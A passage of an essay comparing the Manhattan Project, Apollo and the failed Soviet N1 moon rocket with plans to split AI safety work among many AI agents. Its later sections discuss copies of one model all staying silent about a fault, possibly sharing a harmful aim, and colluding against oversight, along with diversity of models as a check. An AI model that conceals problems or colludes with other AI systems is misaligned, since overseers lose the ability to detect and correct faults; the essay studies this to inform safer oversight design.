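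Neither project is much of a precedent for a pivotal process, because a single government ran each one and could replace a manager or settle a dispute. The Manhattan Project is better evidence for Critch's worry about single acts. The Franck Report predicted that a surprise attack on Japan would lead to an arms race, and an arms race followed. The attack was not the only cause, though, since the Soviet Union would have wanted a bomb anyway.

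### A moon rocket that failed

The Manhattan Project and Apollo are famous because they succeeded, so they don't show how often such projects fail. An estimate of the failure rate would also have to include unsuccessful projects, such as the Soviet attempt to land on the Moon.

The Soviet Union was the first to put a satellite and then a person into space. The N1 rocket was its counterpart to the Saturn V, and Soviet engineers also divided the work into hundreds of subcontracts. According to RussianSpaceWeb, the N1 flew four times between February 1969 and November 1972 and failed every time, and the government canceled the lunar program in May 1974. The second N1 fell back and exploded on July 3, 1969, less than three weeks before Armstrong and Aldrin landed.

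Smithsonian magazine's *Why the Soviets Lost the Moon Race* attributes the Soviet loss to a late start, disorganized management and a shortage of money. The Soviet leadership did not commit to a landing until August 1964, more than three years after Kennedy did. The military, which controlled much of the money, preferred to spend it on missiles.

The N1 project's management was nearly the reverse of NASA's. Sergei Korolev, who led the project, and Valentin Glushko, the leading rocket engine designer, disagreed so bitterly about fuel that they refused to be in the same room. In 1962 a commission chose another designer, Nikolai Kuznetsov, to make the engines. Glushko joined forces with a rival of Korolev's and in 1967 won approval for a competing moon rocket, which the government soon canceled.

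Groves had also paid for competing methods, and Lenfle credits this policy with much of his success. Groves could compare the methods, move people between them and connect them when useful. The Soviet designers, however, had powerful allies and could keep a competing project going for their own reasons. A group of AI agents pursuing several approaches at once would likewise need someone with the authority to close one down.

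Kuznetsov's engines each produced about 150 tons of thrust, compared with about 690 for the main engines of the Saturn V, so the N1's first stage needed thirty engines, while the Saturn V's had five. If each engine works 99 percent of the time and failures are independent, all five will work on 95 percent of flights, but all thirty will work on only 74 percent. A rocket that can keep flying after losing an engine will succeed more often than this, but its designers have to know how the other engines will behave when one stops.

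Testing the Soviet Moon rocket's complete first stage on the ground could have revealed faults that a test of one engine could not. The managers decided not to build the expensive facility this required, so each first stage ran as a whole for the first time at launch. One such fault appeared on the fourth flight. According to *What can software developers learn from the Soviet Moon Landing Program?*, six engines shut down abruptly and sent a shock wave through the liquid in the pipes. Fuel lines burst over engines that were still hot, and the first stage began to break up 107 seconds after launch.

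Mueller also skipped steps by flying the whole Saturn V at once, but only after his engineers had tested its stages on the ground. His approach therefore gives little support to a developer who wants to test the whole sequence without first testing its parts.

The N1's failure shows that talented engineers and a large workforce with the work divided among them are not enough. We can't tell how much of the failure came from poor integration, because the program also started late and had too little money, and more money would have paid for the test facility it lacked.

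### Results that many people have to adopt

In *Technology policy and global warming*, Mowery, Nelson and Martin argue that a "Manhattan Project" or "Apollo Program" for the climate would be a mistake. In both projects, federal agencies designed, paid for and managed the development of a specific solution, and the government was effectively the only customer. New energy technologies, by contrast, have to suit households, farms and power companies around the world, which must buy them and keep them running for decades.

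The first version of such a technology is often expensive and unreliable, and it has to replace something that already works. It improves with use, so developers cannot finish it before people adopt it. Many established firms also stand to lose money. Mowery and colleagues recommend American agricultural research as a better model. The federal government shared this work with the states, and local research stations could adapt to different soils and crops. Studies have consistently found high returns on the public money.

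The Manhattan Project would be a reasonable precedent for dividing up the work on AI if the decisive outcome were a particular device that one government wanted. Making the world's computers secure, or every laboratory's models safe, is more like changing the energy supply. The people who must adopt the result do not work for the project, and attackers keep finding new weaknesses after it ends. Critch's process and Drexler's stable defenses both look more like this second kind of problem.

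Hatz reports that critics of nuclear comparisons have noticed a similar difference. They point out that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, whereas AI has uses throughout the economy and private companies do much of its development.

### Copies in place of people

People on the two projects did useful things that nobody had assigned them. Segrè noticed the danger at Oak Ridge while visiting for another reason, and the punch-card operators invented a way to repair errors. An AI agent can also notice things and improvise, but only with what is in its prompt or what it can reach with its tools. A developer who gives each agent just enough information for its task removes most of the chances to discover something by accident.

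People could also refuse to continue. Leonid Voskresensky, one of Korolev's deputies, argued so fiercely about the missing ground tests that Korolev threatened to beat him with a stick, according to Smithsonian magazine. Voskresensky resigned in 1964, but the N1 went ahead, as the bomb did after Rotblat left. Human objections did little to slow either project, and the larger loss from using AI may be that fewer people are there to notice faults and get them fixed.

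Copies of one model may be more likely than human workers to all stay silent about a problem. Suppose 50 people see evidence that something is seriously wrong, and each has a 10 percent chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them stay silent is 0.9⁵⁰, or about half a percent. Fifty copies of one model might all decide the same way, and the chance of silence could then be as high as 90 percent. The copies might also share a harmful aim, which is hard to imagine of the 125,000 people employed on the Manhattan Project at its peak.

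This is why Drexler wants the systems to differ. He notes that defectors make large conspiracies difficult even among people, and thinks that "intentional diversity can almost guarantee failures of AI-to-AI alignment". Using models from several developers should help, although models trained on much of the same text may still have a lot in common. Diversity helps only if enough of the systems can see the evidence, and very narrow tasks make that less likely.

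Mistakes can also spread through a group of well-meaning copies. Wentworth argues that when each level of a hierarchy chooses which answers to pass upward, the most persuasive answers reach the top, whether or not they are right. At Los Alamos, experiments could correct a persuasive mistake, but a hierarchy of agents that only read one another's answers would lack that check.

Keeping the purpose of a task secret is also harder with a capable model. Ruth Huddleston had no way to work out what her needle measured. A model that has learned from physics textbooks might well guess that it was handling uranium if it were asked to control a machine that separates atoms differing in weight by 1.3 percent. Narrow tasks do not reliably produce narrow abilities either. Yudkowsky gives the example that nobody can build a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones. A developer can restrict what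 an agent is allowed to do, but should not rely on the agent's ignorance the way Groves relied on his operators' ignorance.

In other ways, a sequence of AI tasks could probably achieve more than the historical projects suggest. NASA's centers had fifteen working days to assess a change to one interface, and Abelson had to deliver his results to a theater balcony. MAKER's agents handed over their work about a million times without an error in the final sequence. A developer who finds a good procedure for handing over work can give it to every copy of an AI with almost no effort, whereas Tennessee Eastman had to train thousands of operators. When a critic raised this advantage, Wentworth accepted it but thought researchers should test how much it helps.

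Developers can also easily run the same task twice, once with an explanation of its purpose and once without, and compare the results. Feynman could not do this with the punch-card group, so nobody knows how much his lecture contributed.

Software can record every message and action in a sequence of AI tasks, so investigators would not have to rely on memories from twenty years later, as they do for the calutron contest. But somebody has to read the record and act on it. Engineers had documented the fault behind the Apollo 11 alarms about eighteen months before the landing, but nobody corrected it.
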